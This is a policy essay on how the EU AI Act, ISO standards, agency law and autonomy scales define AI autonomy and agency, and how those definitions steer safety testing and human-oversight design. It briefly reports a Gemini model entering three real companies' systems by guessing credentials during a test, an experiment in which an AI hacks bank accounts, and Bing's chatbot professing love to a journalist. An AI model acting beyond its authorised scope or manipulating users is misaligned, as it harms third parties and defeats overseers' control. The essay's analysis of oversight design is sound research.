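# How legal definitions of autonomy and agency shape technical AI safety research

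## What lawyers and AI researchers mean by autonomy, agency and generality

Technical AI safety research is the part of computer science that tries to keep AI systems from doing serious harm. Researchers measure what the systems can do, try to predict how they will behave in new situations, and build ways to monitor and correct them. For most of its history the field chose its own terms, but that has begun to change. The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act (the AI Act), which entered into force in August 2024, puts duties on companies that supply AI in the EU, and some US states have passed narrower laws for the most capable models. To describe what these laws cover, legislators chose words such as "autonomy" and "general-purpose" that researchers already used, often with slightly different meanings.

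The difference matters because a company has to turn "autonomy" into something its engineers can measure before it can comply with a rule about it. Once they measure it, they may start to design for it. Legal wording can therefore change what safety researchers measure and what developers improve. It is harder to show that this has happened in a given case, since much the same research might have happened anyway.

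### What a statutory definition does

A statutory definition, unlike a dictionary one, has legal consequences: whatever fits it falls under the law, and someone then has duties to perform or facts to prove. *Defining the scope of AI regulations* (Schuett, 2019) separates four parts of a law's scope: what it regulates, whom, where, and from when. Definitions of AI mostly settle what is regulated, but they also affect who is. The question of who is responsible arose in a Chinese criminal case that *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) uses as an illustration. The court convicted the developers of AlienChat, an application built around a language model, of producing obscene material. It placed the fault with them rather than with the underlying model because it found that the parts added around the model had drawn the material out. A court that treated the model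 and application as one thing might have looked for fault further up the supply chain.

An AI agent is a system, today usually built on a language model, that uses tools and takes many steps towards a goal with limited human oversight. Most such agents meet the AI Act's definition of an "AI system", which mentions "varying levels of autonomy", according to *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026). However, most of the Act's substantive duties apply only to systems in its "high-risk" class, and an agent can easily fall outside that class. A company therefore has to work through at least two definitions to learn which duties apply to it, and the one that mentions autonomy excludes few agents.

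These definitions are hard to draft because the requirements for a good one are in tension. Schuett lists six, some drawn from constitutional principles and others from good legislative practice. A definition should include every case that needs regulation and exclude those that don't. It should be precise enough for people to tell whether they are covered, and understandable without expert knowledge. Officials and courts should be able to apply it with the information they normally have, and it should be flexible enough to accommodate technical progress. Schuett assessed existing definitions of AI against these requirements and found that flexibility was the only one they clearly met.

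That result reflects EU legislators' preference, since they reformed telecommunications law in 2002, for "technology-neutral" rules, which address what a technology does and leave the engineering open. A rule that names a technique can become outdated, and companies can avoid it by switching to a technique it does not name. The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act still tied its definition of AI to a list of techniques in an annex, but the final text has no such list. Broad wording reduces legal certainty, since regulators, standards bodies and courts have to fill in later what the legislators left vague. It also does not ensure that legislators anticipate new technology. The 2021 proposal had no rules for general-purpose models, and legislators added them only after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022.

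Schuett recommended defining a law's scope by the techniques, applications and capabilities that cause the risk, rather than by the term "AI". Legislators mostly used the term anyway, and borrowed heavily from existing definitions. Sun and colleagues reviewed more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents alongside the academic literature. They trace most official definitions to a few sources, chiefly papers by the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, and a standard AI textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig. The textbook presents AI as the study of agents, so some of the ambiguity in the legal terms came from computer science.

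### Agency as a way of behaving

Definitions of AI that avoid the word "intelligence" often use "goal" instead, and Schuett notes that this replaces one hard term with another. A definition that uses "goal" still needs an account of what it takes for a machine to have one.

The most permissive account of agency with a serious following comes from philosophy. *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) distinguishes three strategies for predicting what a thing will do. The physical stance uses the thing's material make-up and the laws of physics, as when a cook predicts what will happen to a pot left on the burner. The design stance assumes that the thing will work as its maker intended. Almost anyone can use it to predict when an alarm clock will ring, without knowing whether the clock runs on a spring or a battery, but the prediction can fail if the clock doesn't work as designed. The intentional stance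 treats the thing as a rational agent. The observer works out what it ought to believe, given its situation, and what it ought to want, given its purpose, and then predicts that it will do whatever serves those wants. People play against chess computers this way. Few of them could trace the computer's program, but they can predict that it won't take a knight if doing so would lose it a rook.

Dennett claimed that if the intentional stance predicts a system's behaviour reliably and in quantity, the system really does have beliefs and desires. His *Precis of the intentional stance* (1988) calls such a system an intentional system "whatever its innards". A regulator might like this test because an inspector could establish agency from the outside. The difficulty is that the stance can be applied very widely. Dennett applied it to thermostats, which switch off the boiler once they "believe" the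 room is warm enough, and he told of an electrician who protected a pump by reasoning about what lightning "wants". Systems differ in how much the stance helps an observer predict them, so agency becomes a matter of degree, with no natural place for a statute to draw its line.

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposed a stricter test, defining agents as systems that would adapt their policy (their rule for choosing actions) if their actions affected the world differently. A rock that happens to fit a pipe can block water as well as a valve, but it is not an agent because it would not change if someone widened the pipe.

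In their worked example, a mouse stands in the middle of three squares and chooses left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse moves in the chosen direction with probability 0.75 and slips the other way with probability 0.25. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. The mouse's chance of getting the cheese is therefore 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70 if it chooses right, and 0.30 if it chooses left. If an experimenter reduces the probability that the cheese is on the right to 0.1, and lets the mouse learn this over repeated trials, the two figures swap and a mouse that wants cheese starts going left. A clockwork mouse that always turns right would do equally well in the original set-up, but it would keep turning right after the change. Establishing agency in this sense therefore requires an intervention, because both mice behave the same way until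 the odds change.

The test gives odd results for machine learning. If someone rewires a heater so that it cools, the thermostat behaves as before and fails the test. But its designers would have built it differently had they known, so the thermostat together with the process that created it passes. Kenton and colleagues apply the same reasoning to reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). They count the training process as an agent, but generally not the finished policy, which is frozen after training. The distinction is less clear for agents built on language models. Their weights are frozen too, but if a user tells one in plain words that a command now does the opposite of what it used to, it will often act accordingly. A law that imposes duties on "agents" would have to specify whether it means the trained model, the running system or the developer's whole training process,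 and the causal definition gives different answers for each.

### The other meaning of "agent"

Lawyers used the word "agent" before AI researchers did. In the common law, it means somebody who acts for somebody else. The standard American summary, the Restatement (Third) of Agency, defines agency as a relationship in which one person, the principal, agrees that another will act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control, and the other consents. The agent can then bind the principal, for instance by signing a contract with a third party. This definition does not depend on goals, adaptive behaviour or success. A chess program that pursues checkmate with great skill is not an agent in this sense, because it represents nobody. Software is not a legal person and cannot consent, so on the ordinary reading an AI agent is not an agent in law.

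Legal scholars still find agency law useful, though they disagree on how to use it. Noam Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* (2025) draws on it, and on the economics of delegation, to identify what can go wrong when someone hands work to a system that knows more than they do, has discretion and may not be loyal. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) warns against applying agency law directly to AI agents and instead treats it as a specification of harms to avoid. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) begins by distinguishing legal agents from technical ones, and defines an AI agent as any system that uses AI to choose and take actions towards a goal without a human approving each action. The definition includes a goal but depends mainly on the absence of human approval, which concerns autonomy.

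### Autonomy as a capacity and as a design choice

Two frameworks from 2025 rate autonomy on scales that measure different things. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) treats autonomy as the capacity to act without external direction or control. It adapts its six levels from the ones engineers use for self-driving cars. At A.0, the system can act only as its principal dictates. At A.2, it handles a range of tasks while a person stays engaged and ready to take over. At A.3, it does most things alone but needs input on critical decisions, and at A.5 it works without oversight.

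*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which developers have designed an agent to run without its user's involvement. A very capable agent has low autonomy if it must ask before every step. The paper's five levels are named after the role left to the user, who may be a person or another AI system.

| Level | User's role | How the work divides |
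|---|---|---|
| L1 | Operator | The user plans and decides; the agent helps on request |
| L2 | Collaborator | Both plan and carry out tasks; the user can take over at any time |
| L3 | Consultant | The agent leads and asks for advice and preferences |
| L4 | Approver | The agent turns to the user only when blocked or before consequential actions |
| L5 | Observer | The user can watch the logs and press an emergency off-switch |

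Feng and colleagues run a request for a report on the economic impact of generative AI in the United States through all five levels, with the same model and tools at each. At L1 the user does the research while the agent suggests search terms. At L5 the user sends the request and gets back a finished report with code and figures. They also separate autonomy from agency, which they take to be the capacity to form an intention and carry it out. An agent that can call only a calculator has little agency, but it has a great deal of autonomy if it runs all day without supervision. An agent with a browser and a terminal may have far more agency but less autonomy, if it stops to ask the user at every step.

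If autonomy is a capacity, it rises as models improve, so a law that targets it targets progress in AI. But if it is a design choice, a developer can lower it by adding a confirmation button. Both views are in use. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting a company's in-house agents by risk, adopts the five user roles. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of autonomy scales, presents these roles alongside an earlier scale by Morris and colleagues in which autonomy rises together with generality.

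Ordinary people seem to draw the line differently, based on whether the user or the AI chose the method, which neither of the two scales isolates. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) gave participants a story in which an AI system hacks bank accounts, with a little over 50 people reading each of three versions. When the user had ordered the hacking, participants rated the user as more of a cause than the AI, at 82 against 62 on a 100-point scale. When the user had asked only for money and the AI had picked the method, they rated the user at 51 and the AI at 80. Having the AI choose the goal as well made no significant further difference. This was a short online experiment with an invented crime, so it cannot predict a verdict, but it is relevant because judgments of legal causation rely on common sense.

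### One chatbot and one coding agent

Autonomy is only one of four dimensions in Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's framework, so a regulator learns little about a system from a single word such as "agentic".

Efficacy is a system's power to affect its surroundings. Its score comes from a grid that combines how large an effect the system can have with where it acts: in a simulation, in the world through human intermediaries ("mediated"), or directly in the physical world. A system with modest power in the physical world scores E.3, the same as one with intermediate power in a mediated setting.

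Goal complexity ranges from one goal pursued directly (GC.1) to many subgoals that the system must sequence and balance (GC.4) to goals that the system generates for itself (GC.5). One rough measure is how long a person would take to do the longest tasks the system can reliably finish.

Generality is the breadth of tasks a system can do competently, from a single game (G.1) to the full range of human cognitive work (G.5). The AI Act's term for this is "significant generality". The definition that uses the term gives no figure, but the Act's preamble offers a rough guide of at least a billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) and self-supervised training on a large amount of data. Marcus Hutter's AIXI is a mathematical ideal of generality, an agent defined to perform optimally across all computable environments, but it is of limited use to an inspector because no computer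 can run it.

The table below applies the scheme to two systems. The scores for ChatGPT-3.5, an early chatbot without tools, come from Kasirzadeh and Gabriel. The second system is a hypothetical but typical coding agent that works in a company's code repository, can edit files and run tests, and leaves the release decision to an engineer. Its scores follow from the published level descriptions.

| Dimension | ChatGPT-3.5 | Coding agent | Why they differ |
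|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | A.2 | A.3 | The agent carries out long sequences alone and needs a person for critical decisions |
| Efficacy | E.2 | E.3 | Both reach the world through people, but the agent leaves lasting changes in the code |
| Goal complexity | GC.3 | GC.4 | The agent must order and balance many subgoals, such as fixing a fault without breaking other features |
| Generality | G.3 | G.2 | The chatbot ranges over unrelated subjects; the agent, as deployed, does software |

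The chatbot is the more general of the two but scores lower on every other dimension. Other systems also score higher on some dimensions than on others. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give AlphaGo, the program that mastered the board game Go, a higher autonomy score (A.3) than ChatGPT-3.5 but the lowest efficacy score of the systems they profile (E.1), because its actions affect only the game board. A Waymo driverless car scores A.4 for autonomy and E.4 for efficacy but only G.2 for generality.

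If the engineer then gives the coding agent a password to the company's live servers and stops reviewing its releases, its autonomy rises to A.4. Its efficacy rises too, but it is hard to say by how much, because the grid has no column for a digital environment that is neither a simulation nor dependent on human go-betweens. This gap matters because most agents work in live computer systems. The agent's profile has changed even though the model inside it has not. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel stress that profiles shift with tools and deployment. A law that classifies models when developers release them will miss this kind of shift.

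### From a definition to something engineers optimise

A word in a statute affects researchers' daily work through several steps. The word has a definition, and someone chooses a proxy for the property it describes, meaning a quantity that is easier to measure. Someone then builds a test to measure the proxy, and the company reports the result to a regulator, a customer or the public. Once the result carries a reward or a penalty, developers have a reason to improve it, and the proxy becomes an optimisation target.

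Feng and colleagues set out most of this path in their proposal for "autonomy certificates", in which an outside body would certify the highest level at which an agent may operate. They define autonomy as designed independence from the user. Their proxy for it is the least user involvement the agent needs to reach a pass mark on a set of tasks. The test, called an assisted evaluation, starts with the agent working alone and adds help round by round. If the pass mark is 80%, an agent that scores 60% alone, 72% when a user approves or rejects its actions, and 85% when the user also gives advice would be rated L3. The developer then submits an "autonomy case", a documented argument that the agent will behave at that level and no higher, and the certifying body runs its own private evaluations before issuing a certificate.

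Even this careful version of the proxy departs from the definition, because its result depends on capability, which the framework was meant to keep separate from autonomy. Suppose the developer swaps in a stronger model and leaves the rest of the design alone. If nothing in that design forces the agent to stop and wait, and it now scores 82% unaided, the procedure rates it L5, even though nobody has made a new decision about its autonomy.

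A proxy or category can also fail to match the property it stands for in other ways. It is too broad when it includes things that pose no relevant risk. Schuett's example is the game-playing program, which fits nearly every definition of AI but rarely needs regulation. It is too narrow when it excludes dangerous things. For example, a definition that requires a system to achieve its goals would exempt a driverless car that cannot reliably recognise pedestrians. And it tracks the wrong quantity when it covers roughly the right systems but ranks them by something other than risk. Feng and colleagues find this problem in corporate safety frameworks, the documents in which developers set out which dangerous capabilities they test for. Some of these frameworks base a threshold on whether a system can autonomously complete a task, such as earning its own money. An agent that earns money alone meets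 the threshold and one that needs a user to click "approve" does not, although the two are about equally dangerous.

These mismatches affect research in different ways. A definition that is too broad mostly produces paperwork, because companies document systems that no safety researcher would choose to study. If a definition is too narrow, research on whatever it excludes doesn't get done. A definition that tracks the wrong quantity is the most likely of the three to redirect research, because people try to improve a number that is not quite the one they should care about.

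Pressure makes this worse over time. In 1975, the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once policymakers rely on it for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave Goodhart's law its usual form: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

In a hypothetical example, an agent takes 1,000 actions a day, 10 of which are harmful. Its developer has it request human approval for the 20 actions that look riskiest, which include 8 of the harmful ones. The reviewer has 100 minutes a day, or five minutes per request, and recognises 7 of the 8. A regulator sees that, across the industry, agents that ask for approval more often cause less harm, so it requires approval for at least 20% of actions. The agent now sends 200 requests a day, including 9 of the 10 harmful actions. But the reviewer has only 30 seconds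 for each, starts approving requests with little scrutiny, and recognises 3 of the 9. Oversight, measured by the share of actions sent for approval, has risen from 2% to 20%, while the number of harmful actions stopped has fallen from 7 to 3.

The regulator was right that requests went together with safety, but this was because developers had been choosing them by risk. The rule gave developers a reason to choose by volume instead. No one in this scenario cheats. Feng and colleagues list "meaningless rubber stamping" among the open problems of L4 agents, so the scenario is plausible, though we would need to measure how steeply a reviewer's attention declines. Goodhart's law also has limits. A target does no damage if the only easy way to raise the measure is to improve the property behind it, so a good part of designing a test consists of closing off the other ways.

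### Telling influence from coincidence

All of this describes what could happen. Showing that a legal definition did change research requires evidence linking the change to the definition, and such evidence varies in strength.

A developer's stated reason is the most direct evidence of legal influence, as when a company explains in its safety documentation that it runs a test because a particular provision calls for it. Companies may shade such statements to look diligent or to blame a regulator for an unpopular decision, so an unprompted statement is stronger evidence than one made in a lobbying campaign. Funding can provide equally clear evidence. When a public body uses the legal term in a call for research proposals, researchers who want the grant have to frame their work in that term, and the call documents the influence. The call is less informative about whether the substance of the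 work changed along with the title.

Comparing covered firms with uncovered ones is a way to estimate a law's effect without relying on anyone's testimony. Suppose 20% of the developers under a new law published a certain test before the law took effect and 70% do so afterwards. If developers outside the law went from 20% to 60% over the same period, about 40 of the 50 points probably have another cause, leaving about 10 attributable to the law. This estimate assumes that the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the law. The comparison is hard to make for the AI Act, because the Act covers any provider that places a system on the EU market, wherever the company is based, and any system whose output people use in the EU. Few large developers remain outside it, and the small ones that do differ from covered firms in many other respects.

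The last kind of evidence, timing, is the easiest to find but the weakest, and alone it can show only that an effect is plausible. AI capabilities have grown so quickly that almost any kind of testing has increased since almost any date. Companies also act on drafts, so comparing their behavior before and after a law's official date will understate the law's effect. The influence may also run the other way, since legislators took much of their vocabulary from researchers, as Sun and colleagues document, and they take practices from companies too. When Feng and colleagues wrote in June 2025, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were already using autonomous task completion as a risk threshold in their voluntary frameworks. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models came out a month later. Someone who looked only at the period after the Code would find companies testing for autonomy and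 could easily credit the Code with a practice that preceded it.

The timing of research is better evidence of its motive when a legal deadline moves for reasons unrelated to the research. In June 2026, EU governments gave final approval to delaying the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, until December 2027 for some and August 2028 for others. A testing programme that slowed down after that decision was probably motivated by the deadline, while one that continued at the same pace probably had other reasons.

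## "AI system" in the EU AI Act and its autonomy condition

Apart from the rules on general-purpose models, almost every duty in the AI Act depends on whether a piece of software is an "AI system". Under Article 3(1), such a system runs on a machine, works by design with "varying levels of autonomy", and may show "adaptiveness" once it is in use. The system must also infer "from the input it receives, how to generate outputs", for explicit or implicit objectives. The outputs can be predictions, content, recommendations or decisions, and must be able to influence a physical or virtual environment. In practice, the autonomy condition excludes almost no software, so it doesn't separate software that acts for itself from software that doesn't. Classification depends in nearly every case on whether the software infers how to generate its outputs.

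### From the OECD to Article 3(1)

Earlier engineering definitions were stricter. Sun and colleagues cite one from 2016 that required an autonomous system to perform tasks in an unstructured environment without human supervision. In 2019 an OECD expert group described AI systems more loosely, as operating with "varying levels of autonomy". In its description, every AI system has sensors, operational logic and actuators (the parts that carry out the result), but a human can serve as sensor or actuator. A program that calculates credit scores could therefore count as an AI system even though bank staff approve or refuse the loan. Later documents often described such systems as AI with a low level of autonomy, so the phrase "varying levels" helped keep systems operated by people within the definition.

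The OECD later added inference and "explicit or implicit" objectives. It revised its text with the draft AI Act in view, while EU legislators moved theirs closer to the OECD's. The two texts still differ on autonomy. The OECD defines an AI system without mentioning it, then observes in a separate sentence that such systems "vary in their levels of autonomy". EU legislators put the phrase inside the definition, which made it a condition for counting as an AI system. They also based legal duties on wording that the OECD had written for another purpose. The OECD's 2024 memorandum states that its definition "intentionally does not address" liability and responsibility.

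### Adaptiveness and objectives

In November 2024 two members of the European Parliament, Axel Voss and Svenja Hahn, asked the European Commission how an AI system differs from simple statistics and how the term fits international standards. The answer left many questions open, according to Table.Media's *What is an AI system?* (2025). The Commission gives a fuller answer in its *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025). The Guidelines are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but companies and regulators have little other guidance.

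The Commission splits the definition into seven elements: a machine basis, autonomy, adaptiveness, objectives, inference, outputs, and influence on an environment. A system need not show all seven throughout its life, because some may appear only during development and others only during use. Several elements exclude very little. "Machine-based" covers quantum computers and biological systems that provide computing power, and a "virtual environment" can be a data flow.

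Adaptiveness excludes no systems. It refers to self-learning that changes a system's behaviour during use, so that the same input may later produce a different result. Under Article 3(1), an AI system "may" have this property, and the Commission confirms that a system without it can still qualify. In the causal account of agency by Kenton and colleagues, by contrast, adapting to changed consequences is what makes something an agent. Because adaptiveness is optional, regulators do not have to settle the disputable question of whether current agents "learn" when they save notes and read them back later, which changes their behaviour during use but not their weights.

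The element on objectives is closer to what safety researchers study. Explicit objectives are goals that a developer encodes directly, such as a cost function or a cumulative reward. Implicit objectives are goals that an observer can deduce from the system's behaviour or underlying assumptions, and they may arise from training data or from interaction with the environment. The Commission therefore accepts that a system can have an objective nobody chose. Researchers worry about this happening when a model trained towards one goal ends up pursuing another. Deducing goals from behaviour is also close to Dennett's intentional stance. Like that stance, the Guidelines provide no test for deciding which of several possible goals a system has.

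The Commission distinguishes a system's objectives, which are internal to it, from its intended purpose, which is the use the provider has in mind. For example, a company's virtual assistant might have the objective of accurately answering questions about a set of documents, and the intended purpose of helping one department with certain tasks. Whether the Act's high-risk duties apply depends largely on the system's intended purpose rather than its objectives.

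### What the autonomy condition excludes

Recital 12, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, explains "varying levels of autonomy" as "some degree of independence of actions from human involvement" and some capability to operate without human intervention. The Commission calls this a necessary condition in paragraph 20 of the Guidelines. Under paragraph 17, systems designed to work "solely with full manual human involvement and intervention" do not meet it.

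Paragraph 18 then makes the condition very easy to meet. A system qualifies if it generates the output by itself, which means that nobody controls the output manually or specifies it "explicitly and exactly". It still qualifies if a person must type in every input, or if a person starts the process, checks the result or decides what to do with it. Software that waits for a question, answers it and stops therefore has the required independence, and so does an expert system that only makes recommendations.

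One way to test how much the autonomy condition narrows the definition is to look for software that infers but lacks autonomy. If none exists, removing the condition would not change which systems the definition covers. Paragraph 15 suggests that none does, since the Commission writes there that a system's capacity to infer is "key to bring about its autonomy".

Even a system that a person controls at every moment can meet the autonomy condition. A surgical robot might move only when the surgeon moves, with a trained model that filters out the tremor in the surgeon's hand. The surgeon does not exactly specify the smoothed movement, so the robot meets the condition under paragraph 18.

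The Commission's own examples support the same conclusion. In its discussion of inference, the Commission names about a dozen kinds of software that fall outside the definition, including databases, ordinary spreadsheets, sales dashboards and a program that forecasts tomorrow's temperature from last week's average. Another excluded example is a machine learning system that predicts traffic on a satellite network and allocates power and bandwidth to match. Such a system can run in real time with nobody involved, which makes it far more independent than a chatbot.

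On the Commission's reading, the autonomy condition therefore does almost nothing to separate AI systems from other software. Autonomy does have some influence outside that condition, however, because paragraph 41 explains some of the exclusions partly by a system's limited capacity to "adjust autonomously" its output. Paragraph 20 also requires a "reasonable" degree of independence, which a court could interpret as a real minimum, though nothing in the Guidelines suggests where it would be set.

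### How inference sorts, and where it slips

The definition depends mostly on inference, which the Commission interprets broadly. Inference covers both how developers build a system and how the system produces outputs. Machine learning qualifies, and so do "logic- and knowledge-based approaches", in which people encode rules and facts and the program draws conclusions from them. An email filter that learned from messages labelled "spam" or "not spam" is one of the Commission's standard examples of an AI system.

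In paragraphs 41 to 51 of its guidelines, the Commission excludes some systems from the definition even though they infer. It gives two main reasons, age and performance, and neither describes how a system works. Models that speed up or approximate established optimisation methods, such as linear or logistic regression, are excluded because they do not go beyond "basic data processing", and long use can be a sign of this. Under paragraph 49, a system is also excluded if a basic statistical rule could match its performance, even if the system technically uses machine learning.

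A literal reading of the performance test has odd results. If a shop trains a neural network to forecast sales and it does no better than the historical average, the network is not an AI system. Retraining it on better data so that it beats the average may make it one, although its design and the role of its users have not changed. A spam filter built on logistic regression is also hard to classify. The Commission's spam example covers it, but the Commission's remarks on regression and simple prediction could support an argument for excluding it. The filter probably remains an AI system, because sorting email is not an optimisation problem of the kind the Commission describes.

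This wording could change what companies measure. A firm that wants its forecasting tool to stay outside the Act has a reason to compare the tool with a simple average and keep the results. But engineers often run such comparisons anyway, and the incentive affects simple statistical tools rather than the systems safety researchers study.

The Commission's treatment of chess programs is more directly inconsistent. A minimax program searches possible moves on the assumption that each side will choose its best reply, and scores the resulting positions with a hand-written formula. In paragraph 48, the Commission excludes such a program from the definition as a "classical heuristic" that learns nothing from data. But in paragraph 39, it counts "search and optimisation methods" among the logic- and knowledge-based approaches that qualify. Minimax is a search method, and its scoring formula encodes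 human knowledge of chess. The exclusion is sensible as policy, since it removes the kind of game-playing program that Schuett used to show that definitions of AI are too broad, but the Commission declares it rather than deriving it from the definition. If the developer replaces the formula with a small neural network trained on past games, the program probably becomes an AI system, although its independence from the player hasn't changed.

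### A stricter definition of autonomy

The international standard for AI vocabulary defines autonomy much more narrowly than the AI Act does. *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (ISO/IEC 22989, 2022) defines an autonomous system as one capable of "modifying its intended domain of use or goal" without outside intervention, control or oversight. A system that works without human intervention under specified conditions is "automated", and one that operates under outside control or oversight is "heteronomous". The standard's note on AI systems refers to "varying levels of automation", where the AI Act uses "autonomy". The standard defines even an "AI agent", which senses its environment and acts to achieve its goals, as an automated entity.

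Both definitions have official standing in Europe, because the European standards body CEN approved ISO/IEC 22989 as a European standard in June 2023 (CEN-CENELEC, *Information technology*, 2023). The European Commission cites the standard in its Guidelines to show that its reading of "inference" is compatible with it, but makes no such comparison for autonomy, where the two definitions plainly differ.

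The ISO definition is also unusual among technical ones. *Autonomous systems*, a glossary entry by the German digital transformation research institute bidt, points out that the ISO definition conflicts with those in which people set the goal in advance. For example, the German engineering academy acatech calls a system autonomous if it can reach a predetermined goal independently and adapt to the situation. Similarly, the US standards institute NIST's framework for unmanned systems refers to goals "as assigned by its human operator(s)". Under both, the system chooses how to reach the goal, but the ISO definition also requires it to be able to change the goal or the area in which it operates.

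The table applies both European meanings to four systems. One is the previous section's coding agent, which leaves releases to an engineer.

| System | Autonomy in the Commission's sense | Inference | AI system under Article 3(1)? | Autonomy in the ISO/IEC sense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam filter trained on labelled email | Yes: nobody specifies each verdict | Yes: it learned from data | Yes | No: its task is fixed |
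| Minimax chess program | Yes: it selects its own moves | No under paragraph 48, though paragraph 39 suggests yes | No, on the Commission's view | No: it can only play chess |
| Chatbot | Yes, although it waits for each message | Yes | Yes | No: the user sets the topic and task |
| Coding agent | Yes | Yes | Yes | Normally no: it chooses subgoals for a task someone else set |

The result is the same in every row under the Commission's version of autonomy, and also under the ISO version, though there the coding agent's result is in some doubt. Neither version distinguishes the chatbot from the coding agent, although the agent can do far more without a person.

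The ISO definition is nonetheless closer to what worries people about loss of control. In September 2026, Google disclosed that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*). The model had guessed credentials that it believed were within the scope of the test. It certainly acted outside its intended domain, but it was still pursuing the assigned goal, and one could argue that it mistook the limits of its domain rather than changed them. If a law applied only to systems with ISO-style autonomy, that argument would have to be settled before the law could apply, and the law would cover almost nothing until a system had shown that it could escape its limits. The AI Act's weak condition at least avoids these problems.

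### "AI agent" as a term without a legal category

The European Commission sees no need for a separate legal category of agents. Its help-site answer *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* notes that people use "AI agent" inconsistently and that the Act does not define the term. An agent typically contains a general-purpose model. It is typically also an AI system, because it usually has an interface, which is a system component. The Commission therefore considers the Act's definitions of an AI system and a general-purpose model "sufficient to cover AI agents", though it describes its regulatory thinking on agents as preliminary.

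Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's head of digital policy, gave the Commission's first views on AI agents, saying that the Act covers them "mainly" through their general-purpose elements, according to MLex's *AI agents covered by EU rules ‘mainly’ as general-purpose AI systems*. Bertuzzi's *EU Commission’s preliminary views on AI agents raise legal applicability question* (2025) reports that Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green member of the European Parliament, was not convinced. He asked for clarification in November 2025 and warned that the definition of "AI system" might not capture agents' autonomous actions.

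Lagodinsky's doubt looks weak as a point about Article 3(1). An agent's command to delete a file is an output that influences a virtual environment, and the agent trivially meets the autonomy condition under paragraph 18. The doubt is stronger when applied to the rest of the Act, since the Commission states in its Guidelines that the "vast majority" of AI systems will face no requirements under it.

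In *Mind the Gap*, Osmond and Jego (2026) compared eleven official and corporate descriptions of agentic AI with the technical documentation of six developers. They call the phrase "levels of autonomy" a fallacy because, in their view, a language model becomes an agent through a change of structure, when a developer places it in a loop. The model produces text, the surrounding software reads part of that text as a command and runs it, and the result goes back to the model. This repeats until a stopping condition is met. On this view, an old, small model in such a loop is highly agentic if it has write access to a database, while the most advanced model has no agency if it only writes text.

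The loop would make a good legal criterion, because an inspector can check whether a system has one. It would also separate the chatbot from the coding agent, which neither definition in the table does. But autonomy can still have levels, because loops differ in how often they stop for approval. The five user roles of Feng and colleagues grade this difference. Osmond and Jego concede the point in their proposed definition, which calls for "minimal human intervention once objectives are set", since "minimal" is a matter of degree.

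In *The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem*, Lasser-Chere, Akidau and Millstone (2026) argue more broadly that terms borrowed from psychology lead regulators to picture a subject with intentions and a stable character. Their main legal example is the AI Act's ban on AI systems that deploy "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques". They fear that this wording leads enforcers to look for the system's intentions, when they should ask what it produced and who configured it. They make similar objections to the Act's rules on emotion recognition, human oversight and consistent performance, but do not address Article 3(1).

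Their criticism applies less well to the Act's definition. "Autonomy", "objectives" and "infers" suggest a mind, but the Commission has translated them into fairly mechanical terms: an output that nobody specified, a cost function, and a technique for deriving outputs from data. Lasser-Chere and colleagues open with Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which professed love for a journalist in 2023. Microsoft said the model became "confused" in long conversations, and limited their length. Lasser-Chere and colleagues suggest that more technical language might have pointed engineers towards software that detects when outputs drift from their normal pattern. But they acknowledge that they cannot show that different words would have led to different engineering, and that limiting a conversation's length makes sense on purely technical grounds.

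A reasonable reply to both criticisms is that a threshold definition need not measure degrees of autonomy if later provisions do. Article 3(1) only has to settle what counts as an AI system. Under the Guidelines, the level of autonomy is an important consideration when a provider designs human oversight. Annex XIII of the Act lists a model's autonomy and tool use among the criteria for deciding that it poses systemic risk, and the EU's Code of Practice also covers autonomous capabilities. The Commission's scientific and ethics advisory groups also treat autonomy as a matter of degree. In November 2026 they called for stronger testing and safeguards for "highly autonomous" deployments, according to DG Humana's *When advisers say AI must protect human agency* (2026).

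The reply is sound as a point about drafting, because a broad threshold with graduated duties is less likely to miss something than a narrow one. But it depends on the later provisions having a way to distinguish levels of autonomy, and Annex XIII lists "level of autonomy" as a factor without giving a scale. Annex XIII also attaches autonomy to the model, although much of an agent's autonomy comes from the software around it. And an agent that is neither high-risk nor built on a model with systemic risk may never fall under a provision that takes its degree of autonomy into account.

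### A scale built from source code

Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025) made one attempt to build such a scale in *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*. They rated agents without running them, by examining the orchestration code that connects a language model to its tools, to other agents and to the user. Their test case was AutoGen, an open-source framework for building agents.

Their scale measures impact and oversight. Impact covers the actions an agent can take and the environment it can reach. Oversight covers how the developer organised the agents' interactions, how often the agents consult a person, and how easily someone can see what they are doing. Each of these five attributes has three levels, and specific settings in the code indicate which one applies. For human involvement, for instance, AutoGen has a setting with the values "always", "terminate" and "never". Three researchers scored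 ten applications, then agreed on a rating for each. The last column gives Fleiss' kappa, which measures how closely the researchers' scores matched before they settled on those ratings, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

| Attribute | Lowest autonomy | Highest autonomy | Applications rated low / middle / high | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | Conversation only | Can run any code | 0 / 2 / 8 | 0.30 |
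| Environment | Limited internet, memory and computing power | Open internet and the host machine | 1 / 2 / 7 | 0.60 |
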